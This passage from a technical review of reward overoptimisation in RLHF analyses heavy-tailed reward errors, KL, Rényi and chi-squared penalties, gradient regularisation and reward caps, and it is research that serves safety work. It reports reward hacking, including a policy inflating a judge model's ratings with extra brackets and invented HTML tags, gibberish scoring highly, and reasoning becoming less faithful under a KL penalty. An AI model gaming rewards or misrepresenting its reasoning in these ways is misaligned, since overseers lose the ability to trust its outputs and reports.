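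Kwa and colleagues find the same difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors when they select responses above a score threshold instead of using a KL penalty. Suppose the true reward is normal with variance 1 and a response has a proxy reward (true reward plus error) of at least 100. If the error is also normal with variance 1, the expected true reward is about 50. If the error has a tail of $x^{-2}$, the expected true reward is about 0.02, because a very large error is then much more likely than a very large true reward.

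### Whether the premises hold

The proxy reward can always be split into true reward and error, because the error is defined as the proxy reward minus the true reward. The assumption that the true reward is light-tailed is more debatable. Reward models work on a log-odds scale, and nobody knows the right scale for what people want. If a quantity is normally distributed on one scale, its exponential is heavy-tailed. Some true rewards, such as a trading agent's profits, are plausibly heavy-tailed anyway. If the true reward is heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence doesn't limit how far it could rise or fall.

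The next premise is that the error is heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online version of the argument, gives several reasons to expect this in future. Agents trained in physics simulators sometimes exploit bugs that produce values thousands of times larger than normal. A person or model that rates answers on an open-ended scale might be manipulated into giving a huge score. An agent rewarded for wealth might gain most from a tiny chance of hacking its bank account. But these examples come from outside ordinary RLHF. In two reward models that the post mentions, no score reached 100. If scores stay below 100, a response that the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts adds less than 0.1 points to the average.

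Even if such policies exist, training has to find them. Ziegler and colleagues used two million responses in their long training run. In the worked example, that many responses from the reference policy would have only a 2% chance of including one that scores above 10,000. Training could still reach such a policy gradually by reinforcing less extreme responses first. GRPO also reduces the effect of extreme scores, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 where the other 15 scores are equal, one outlier gets an advantage of 3.9 whether it scores 100 or 10,000 points more than the others.

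A commenter on the post objected that developers would notice such large rewards during training. The reply was that detection is difficult but not impossible, and that the concern is about future methods that optimise better or hide their training samples from people. The objection seems right for current RLHF, where the training code records every score.

Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that the low-KL policies are only one family among many that score well. Which one training reaches may depend on how the KL term enters the objective. Suppose the error is independent of the true reward and heavy-tailed up to some enormous maximum. With a fixed $\beta$, the weights still split into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so the optimal policy improves the true reward as much as it would without the error. With a fixed KL budget, extreme errors raise the score so much more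 per nat than improvements in the true reward do that the optimal policy uses almost none of the budget to improve the true reward.

Kwa and colleagues expect the same outcome from a KL budget, or from a $\beta$ that adjusts to hit a KL target. In the earlier three-response example, a budget limited how often the policy could produce the exploit, but if errors are heavy-tailed, even a rare exploit is enough to dominate the score.

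### Light tails without independence

Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation, although Theorem 4 seems to imply that it shouldn't happen when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the true reward. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

Even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, the expected true reward may not keep rising with the proxy reward. In the paper's counterexample, the true reward is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A very high proxy reward then almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error. The paper gives the limit of the expected true reward as 0, but it is 1, because among the mediocre responses,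 those with a true reward near 1 need the least error to reach a high proxy reward. With either value, the expected true reward stays finite while the proxy reward grows without limit.

A similar pattern can make best-of-$n$ fail on questions with a correct answer. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume that correct and incorrect answers both have normally distributed scores. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with $n$ and eventually falls to zero. The highest-scoring incorrect answer catches up at roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

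$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the scores for correct ($c$) and incorrect ($w$) answers. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for incorrect ones, this happens at about 3,000 samples. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.5, it happens at about 7. A reward model with light tails can therefore still be misleading if its errors vary more on incorrect answers.

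### What tests of reward models have found

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat. To judge how heavy the tails of the score distributions were, they compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which measures how far the highest scores spread out on a logarithmic scale. The estimate settles near 0.5 for a tail of $x^{-2}$ but doesn't settle for a light tail.

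Pythia's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores on texts generated by Llama. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier and a Hill estimate that stayed near 0.2 over part of its range. The Llama result matters more because no one would use random tokens as a reference policy.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran an adversarial search, which repeatedly changed tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of −0.3 for Llama's texts. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,340, or about −10 per token. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of

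$$0.01 \times (\log 0.01 + 1{,}340) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

and would gain only 0.026 points, which is over 500 nats per point. The same 13.35 nats would pay for keeping only the best one in 600,000 of Llama's own responses, which would raise the score far more. To cost one nat per point, a text this improbable would need to score about 1,340 points above average.

The search found no sign of a way to get a very large score with a small KL distance, but it doesn't rule one out. It covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts. It also targeted only high scores, so it could have missed texts with somewhat lower scores that Llama is much more likely to write.

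Newer work gives reasons for caution about tail estimates, whether they indicate heavy or light tails. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model of the tail nor checked whether the estimate stayed stable as the cutoff moved. Zhou ran such checks on toxicity scores for texts from four language models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The four models also seemed to have very heavy tails, with indices between 0.9 and 1.2, because scores piled up near their upper limit of 1. After a transformation that removed the limit, the indices were between −0.18 and 0, indicating light tails. These were not reward-model scores, but the same problems could affect those too.

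Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the reward tail separately for each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. However, they scaled rewards to between 0 and 1, so a "heavy" tail in their sense means that many responses score near the maximum, rather than that a few have enormous scores.

Reward models can give very high scores to worthless text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found gibberish to which a top-ranked reward model gave average scores of 34 and 44, compared with 17 for reference answers from GPT-5. They applied no KL penalty, so this doesn't show that a policy can produce such text while staying at a small KL divergence from the reference policy. A policy can gain 26 points this way with a KL divergence of less than about one nat per point only if the reference policy writes such text more than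 once in 200 billion attempts.

### Rényi divergence

The cheap policies all make some rare responses vastly more likely. KL divergence takes the logarithm of that increase, so a 100,000-fold rise counts as only 11.5. Other measures charge much more for it. The *Rényi divergence* of order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

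It approaches KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and never falls as $\alpha$ rises. At order 2 it equals $\log(1 + \chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right].$$

The table applies these measures to the earlier example and to two more extreme versions of it.

| Scores above | Policy's probability | Rise in average score | KL | $\chi^2$ | Rényi, order 2 |
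|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.0105 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.0017 | 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.0002 | 1 million | 13.8 |

As the gain grows, the KL divergence falls but the other two rise. For ordinary selection, though, the Rényi divergence is only slightly larger than the KL divergence. Best-of-1,000 is 5.9 nats from the reference policy in KL divergence and 6.2 in Rényi divergence of order 2. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the Rényi divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest factor by which any response's probability increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives two remedies, capping this factor and using a bounded reward.

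Zhang and colleagues, in the paper on tail-aware bounds cited earlier, work out the best policy under a Rényi budget. Unless the budget is large enough to put all the probability on top-scoring responses, the policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \max\{r(y) - t,\, 0\}^{1/(\alpha - 1)},$$

with the threshold $t$ set so that the policy uses the whole budget. This is a *truncated power law*. Responses below the threshold get no probability at all. Above it, weights grow as a power of the score, and at order 2 they grow in a straight line. Under a KL penalty they grow exponentially.

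In the three-response example, the reference policy gave a plain answer (score 0) 70% of the time, a better answer (score 1) 29% of the time and an exploit (score 5) 1% of the time. At order 2 with $t = 0$, the best policy gives the better answer 85% of the time and the exploit 15%, at a KL divergence of 1.32 nats from the reference policy. With a KL budget of 1.32 nats instead, the best policy gives the better answer 30% of the time and the exploit 42%. At order 2, a high enough score can still make the exploit the most likely response, because the weight on a response rises linearly with its score above the threshold. If the exploit scored 50, the best policy with the same threshold would give it 63% of the time.

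Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain. If $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp((|r - \mu|/C)^\theta)] \le 2$ for some positive $C$ and $\theta$, where $\mu$ is the average score under the reference policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; C\left(2^{1/\theta}\,\big[D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + c\big]^{1/\theta} + 2\right),$$

where $c$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\theta$. Values of $\theta$ below 1 allow heavy tails such as $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, but no value allows a power law such as $x^{-2}$. The limit applies to the proxy reward, so it rules out runaway scores without guaranteeing that responses improve. It is also loose, since it allows some gain even at a divergence of zero.

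The paper tests this idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on a reward model with artificially heavy-tailed scores. Each score was raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, so at the 8th power a score of 3 becomes 6,561. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. All runs used $\beta = 1$, and at the same $\beta$ a Rényi penalty is at least as large as a KL penalty for any given policy, so part of the improvement may come from the penalty's size rather than its shape. The paper also notes that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the experiment is a stress test.

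### Chi-squared divergence and correlated proxies

A limit on $\chi^2$ controls the average of anything with a finite variance. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \le \sigma \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

For a tail of $x^{-3}$, which is still heavy, $\sigma$ is 0.87, so the limit is finite. For $x^{-2}$, the variance is infinite, so even this inequality gives no finite limit.

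Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL regularisation is too weak for methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. They add a $\chi^2$ term to DPO by changing one line, and prove that the modified method resists overoptimisation. Their guarantee requires the data to cover the good policy one hopes to match, but not every possible policy.

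Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use $\chi^2$ to bound the true reward itself. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation $\rho > 0$ on the reference policy's behaviour. Let $u$ and $v$ be the proxy and true rewards, each shifted and rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Then $u = \rho v + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\, w$, where $w$ also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under the new policy the average of $w$ is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

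$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] - \sqrt{(1 - \rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. This needs no assumption about independence.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every true reward with the given correlation and choose the policy that does best in the worst case. For a given policy, the worst case is

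$$\rho\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[u] - \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[u]^2}.$$

Best-of-$n$ shows how far these guarantees reach. The table assumes normal scores and a correlation of 0.8, with rewards in standard deviations.

| $n$ | Gain in proxy reward | $\chi^2$ | True reward is at least (Laidlaw and colleagues) | True reward is at least (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
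| 16 | 1.77 | 7.3 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49 | −2.1 | −1.9 |

By $n = 100$, neither bound rules out harm. If the two rewards were jointly normal, the true reward would have risen by 2 standard deviations, so the bounds are conservative. Like the KL penalty, the bounds limit good changes as much as bad ones, so these methods suit a reference policy that is already capable.

In the RLHF experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best $\chi^2$ penalty 16.94. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs, which was 0.27, but the $\chi^2$ runs were more consistent.

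### Occupancy measures

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also use the divergence to compare policies' *occupancy measures* instead of their actions alone. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations it encounters and actions it takes, usually with less weight on later steps. Penalising only differences in actions can miss large differences in outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference policy, but it pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

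In that simulation, penalties on actions did not improve on the reference policy's true reward of about −73,000. A $\chi^2$ penalty on the occupancy measure reached −48,000, close to the −43,000 from training directly on the true reward. In ordinary RLHF, penalising actions and penalising the occupancy measure are equivalent, because each episode consists of one prompt and one response. Kwa and colleagues note that their result also applies to KL divergence between occupancy measures, so comparing occupancy measures instead of actions doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails.

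Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and use its output to estimate the probability ratios. Liu and colleagues found that this network was trained too little and that the agent still visited situations the reference policy never reached, which the guarantees don't cover. Training the network more reduced these visits, and the worst-case method then gave better worst-case rewards than the original method across five environments, including RLHF.

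Both guarantees also depend on the correlation $\rho$, which nobody knows. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, choosing 0.4 for RLHF and 0.9 for diabetes treatment. Comparing the proxy with human judgements on a sample could give an estimate, but heavy tails make such estimates unreliable. An exploit that appears once in 100 million responses and scores 10,000 adds 1 to the variance of the proxy reward. If the variance would otherwise be 1 and the correlation 0.8, the exploit lowers the correlation to about 0.57, and no realistic sample would reveal the difference.

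## How well KL penalties work in training runs

As training moves a policy away from its reference policy, the true reward usually rises and then falls. A KL penalty might raise this whole curve, so that the policy gets more true reward at the same distance from the reference policy. Or it might only make the policy settle at some point on the same curve, in which case stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment would work just as well.

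### The 2022 test

Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. They ran PPO with several penalty coefficients. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, whatever its coefficient. A larger coefficient made the gold score level off earlier.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, as expected from an objective that penalises divergence. The gold score was no higher, so all of the extra proxy reward was error. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

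A penalty that acts like early stopping can still be useful, but only with the right coefficient. In the earlier example of an RL curve with invented constants, the gold score peaks at 1.8 at 20 nats. A penalised run that settles at 20 nats reaches this peak, and so does an unpenalised run that stops there. If $\beta$ is too small and the policy settles at 60 nats, the gold score is 1.4. Finding the right $\beta$ or the right time to stop requires some measure of the true reward.

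Gao and colleagues warned that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. PPO's clipping slowed the policy's drift in every run, so the experiment compared clipping alone with clipping plus a KL penalty.

### Training without a reference policy

Later experiments support the KL penalty more strongly. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced it with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output but does not depend on the reference policy. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries.

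The smaller model overoptimised at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which works well with a KL penalty, regardless of the size of the entropy bonus. Training was more stable at a tenth of that rate, and the runs whose KL divergence stayed under control won about 50–55% of their comparisons, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning. But a run with no bonus also won about 50%, so the lower learning rate seems to explain the improvement better than the bonus does.

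The larger model did worse. Even at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, no run without a KL penalty beat the starting model. Training with the penalty gave strong results in the same number of steps at a learning rate 20 times higher. Tightening PPO's clipping limit from 20% to 0.01% didn't help the runs without the penalty either.

Entropy rose in the runs that overoptimised and fell in the good ones. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the entropy bonus makes reward hacking worse. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, since a policy that starts producing gibberish might become more random anyway. They also tried penalising entropy, which worked for the smaller model, but the larger one either barely learned or overoptimised.

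The KL penalty needed careful tuning. Of two runs that differed only in $\beta$, one ended with a high win rate and the other overoptimised. The best $\beta$ also varied between models trained on the same data. A KL divergence that was safe for one model was not necessarily safe for the other. With the entropy bonus, the two sizes ended at almost the same divergence, but only the larger model collapsed.

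*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) reports that DPO and REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, needed strong KL regularisation to avoid reward hacking. The tasks were summarisation and answering users' requests, with Gemini as the judge.

These experiments show that a well-chosen penalty can keep a run from collapsing. They don't show whether it works better than early stopping, because an entropy-only run might have done as well if someone had stopped it in time.

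### A comparison that allows early stopping

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, come closer to separating the two effects. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results. The researchers tuned the strength of each method separately and stopped every run early, including those without a penalty, based on the win rate during training.

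| Win rate against reference responses | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty beat unpenalised training by 4 to 9 percentage points. If the stopping rule picked roughly the best stopping point in each run, the penalty must have had a benefit beyond that of early stopping.

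The difference from the 2022 result may come from the algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so PPO-style clipping had no effect. An explicit penalty may help more when nothing else limits how quickly the policy changes. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two experiments also differ in models, data and judges.

### Gradient regularisation

Even when a KL penalty works, it doesn't correct the score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that under a tighter limit on KL divergence, training still maximises the same flawed reward, only over fewer policies. Gradient regularisation, the last method in the table, is instead meant to steer the policy towards responses that the reward model scores accurately.

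Suppose two responses say almost the same thing, but the reward model gives one 3 more points because of odd formatting. If people would value them about equally, the reward model must be wrong about at least one. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a policy will produce many such pairs if it is on a narrow peak in the score, where small changes to a response cause large drops.

They turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's error. Let $P$ be the probability that two responses from the policy are so similar that their true rewards differ by at most $a$, while their scores differ by more than $b$, with $b > a$. The reward model's comparison loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

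$$2\,\big(\sigma(b) - \sigma(a)\big)^2\, P.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, this is about $0.1P$. A policy that produces fewer such pairs has a smaller guaranteed error, though the reward model may be wrong in other ways.

To keep the policy away from narrow peaks, they subtract a penalty on the gradient of the average score $J$, which measures how quickly the score changes as the model's weights change:

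$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \gamma\, \|\nabla J\|^2.$$

The gradient is zero at the top of any peak but large on the sides of a narrow one. The penalty therefore steers training towards broad, flat regions, where small changes to the weights make little difference.

Calculating the effect of this penalty exactly would take a lot of computation, so the code approximates it. It computes the gradient, moves the weights a small distance along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and divides the difference between the two gradients by the distance. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

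In the AlpacaFarm experiment, gradient regularisation without a KL penalty did best at all three model sizes. Ackermann and colleagues also repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with two more starting models and reward models. Gradient regularisation's advantage was largest with the weaker reward models, but reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

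The theory treats responses as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete. It also assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, but in mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. A reward model can also give wrong scores throughout a flat region. If it overrates all long answers, for example, lengthening an answer slightly may never cause a sudden jump in the score, and gradient regularisation might not prevent padding. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that flat regions can be incorrect, though they did not see this happen.

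Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also change which updates training trusts. They assume that reward hacking often comes from errors that flip the sign of a response's advantage, so that training reinforces a bad response. For each response, they calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip that sign:

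$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\|h - \bar h\|}.$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, $h$ is the reward model's list of features for the response, and $\bar h$ is the group average of those lists. Training multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a response with $\Delta = 0.5$ keeps 80% of its advantage, while one with $\Delta = 0.05$ gets a multiplier of −1, which reverses the update. On summarisation and AlpacaFarm, this method won more comparisons than the alternatives in most settings, with a gold reward model as the judge.

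### Why resetting the reference can help

Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. As shown earlier, if each stage reached its best policy, $T$ stages with coefficient $\beta$ would produce the same policy as one stage with coefficient $\beta/T$. Ackermann and colleagues derive the same result, which suggests that resets should have no advantage over a weaker penalty.

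In one experiment, models were trained to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. On Pythia 1B, none of a range of fixed KL penalty coefficients matched the resets when the gold score was plotted against the KL divergence from the starting model. The resets also produced large gains on other models, with one exception.

| Win rate against reference summaries | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
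|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| With resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Their explanation is that resets change the path training takes. After each reset, the score rises quickly and the gradient becomes large, then the score levels off. If training continues, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate. The next stage starts from a policy whose responses the reward model can score more accurately.

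Measurements on Pythia 1B fit this account. Ackermann and colleagues estimated how sharp the peak was by making 32 random changes to the weights and recording the largest fall in score. In each stage, this fall, the gradient and the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses all shrank together. They therefore continued each stage after the score had stopped rising, even though resetting as soon as it levelled off would have been quicker.

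The formula for the best policy describes only the result of perfect training, so it doesn't cover this. Resets need many more updates, however, and in the AlpacaFarm experiment they did no better overall than an ordinary KL penalty.

He and colleagues report a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence for their blended reference, but part of the improvement may come from how they measure KL. They plot their own method against a weighted measure that includes its divergence from the current policy, which can be smaller than its divergence from the starting model.

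### Whether a larger coefficient is safer

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a large $\beta$ can make later reward hacking worse, even though it may seem the cautious choice when the right value is uncertain. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of $\beta$, then used reinforcement learning to train each version on mathematics questions. The proxy reward in this second stage was the average score of three smaller reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

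Sahoo and colleagues divided each reward by the size of its starting value. They then measured hacking damage by adding up the amounts by which the proxy exceeded the true reward during the run. The damage was 31.1 at $\beta = 0.31$, 43.0 at $\beta = 1$ and 145.8 at $\beta = 2.38$.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. With only three values, the damage would rise in this order one time in six by chance. The same $\beta$ also set the strength of the penalty during the second stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cautious DPO from that of a stronger penalty later.

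The measure of damage is also doubtful. It excludes every moment when the proxy reward was below the true reward, which was most of the time. At the smallest $\beta$, the gap once reached about −3 million, probably because a starting value was close to zero.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a large $\beta$ makes responses less varied and so leaves fewer ways to improve. But the three models had almost the same entropy after DPO, between 0.81 and 0.82. Their argument for this mechanism also implies the opposite, that entropy rises with $\beta$.

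### When code clips the penalty

The penalty that code applies may be weaker than $\beta$ suggests. The log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a response can be extreme, which makes training noisy, so code often clips it to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study the cost of doing so. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and compare the clipped objective, estimated from a sample with the proxy reward, with the exact objective under the true reward. With high probability, the two differ by at most

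$$(1 + 2\beta\tau)\,s \;+\; C\sqrt{L} \;+\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{|\ell| - \tau,\, 0\}\big].$$

Here $s$ reflects the limited sample of prompts and responses. $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on data like its training data, and $C$ grows as the policy moves away from that data. The last term is the effect of clipping, where $\ell$ is the log-ratio before clipping. More prompts and responses reduce $s$ but not the other two terms.

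A higher threshold makes the estimate noisier but distorts the penalty less. The bound is smallest when the code clips a fraction $2s$ of responses. For a 95% guarantee with four responses to each prompt, that fraction is about 14% with 1,000 prompts and about 1.4% with 100,000.

This rule chooses a threshold to balance two sources of error in the objective, not to prevent exploits. Clipping limits the penalty on any response to $\beta\tau$, however much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model does. In the three-response example at $\beta = 1$, a policy that always gives the exploit normally has a penalty of 4.6 points. Clipping log-ratios at 1.5 reduces that penalty to 1.5 points, so the best policy gives the exploit every time instead of half the time.

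### Why many reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Several recent recipes for training models to reason omit the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites DAPO, a 2025 recipe from Yu and colleagues. They argued that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may need to move far from where it started, so there is no reason to prevent this if its reasoning improves. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo as other 2025 examples, and note that Kimi's developers kept the penalty to make training more stable.

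In most of these recipes a program checks the answers, so a higher reward usually means more correct answers, however far the policy has moved. Ackermann and colleagues show how much this matters by training the same models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. In one version, a program checked the final answer and its format. In the other, a small language model judged correctness instead, comparing each response with the correct answer and rating it from 1 to 5.

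| Reward for correctness | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the program supplied the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's. When the judge supplied it, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty but reached 55.5% with one. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to inflate its ratings from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the rating could never exceed 5.

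Dropping the KL penalty makes sense when the reward is hard to exploit. It is riskier when a learned reward model or judge gives the score, as in ordinary RLHF.

Training can still go wrong when a program checks the answers. In the GSM8K experiment, the unpenalised policy concentrated too much on the reward for correct formatting, which is easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer. On MATH, a harder problem set, unpenalised training kept improving accuracy on the easiest questions after step 250, but accuracy on the harder ones fell slightly. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. "Uneven learning" might be a better name, because the answers rewarded as correct were still correct.

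It is unclear how common KL penalties are at the leading companies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noted in June 2026 that the published methods of DeepSeek and Kimi include a KL penalty or something equivalent, but that the training details of proprietary frontier models aren't public.

### What the penalty preserves

A KL penalty can also preserve the reference policy's mistakes. If two responses get the same reward, the best penalised policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference policy. Suppose a faulty program accepts both a wrong answer and the right one, and the reference policy gives the right answer seven times as often as the wrong one. The best penalised policy will too, whatever the value of $\beta$.

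*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that training without a penalty can do better than this. The researchers used a transformer with 101,706 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. It learned 64 single-digit multiplications, and its answer could be any two-digit string. For each question, the checking program accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's answers that the program would accept were wrong.

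When the program accepted each planted answer on only one question, training without a penalty reduced this share to 2.5%. The model uses the same weights for every question, so when the program rejected an answer on the other 63 questions, the model also became less likely to give it on the one question where it would earn a reward.

This protection disappeared when the same wrong answer was accepted for every question. The final share averaged 16% in the main experiment but varied widely between runs. With GRPO, the share rose by 66 percentage points.

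Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the case where each planted answer worked on one question. At $\beta = 0.3$, the share of wrong answers stayed at its original level, and accuracy was 82.1% instead of 97.8%. If 13% of accepted answers are wrong, accuracy can't exceed about 87%, so these mistakes account for most of the loss. The other 5 percentage points come from answers that the program rejects but the penalised policy still sometimes gives.

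The same reasoning suggests that a penalty should help when a wrong answer earns a high reward on every question, because the reference policy then gives that answer less often than a policy trained without the penalty would. The model was tiny and the researchers planted the errors, so the size of these effects may be very different in a real language model. But the results show that how well the penalty works depends on how the reference policy behaves.

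UK AISI found that the KL penalty can also make a model's written reasoning a less faithful account of what the model does.

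## Capping the reward: ceilings, sigmoids, thresholds and fixed margins

A KL penalty leaves the score alone and charges the policy for moving. Another approach is to change the score, so that beyond some level a higher one earns the policy little or nothing. The simplest version is a ceiling. Training replaces the score $r$ with

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \min(r, c),$$

so every response that scores above $c$ counts as if it scored exactly $c$.

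In the earlier three-response example, the reference policy gives a plain answer (score 0) 70% of the time, a better answer (score 1) 29% of the time and an exploit (score 5) 1% of the time. A ceiling of 1 lowers the exploit's score to 1, so it ties with the better answer. The best penalised policy keeps tied responses in the reference policy's ratio, here 29 to 1. As $\beta$ shrinks towards 0, the better answer's share therefore approaches 97%, and the exploit's share stays below 3.4%.

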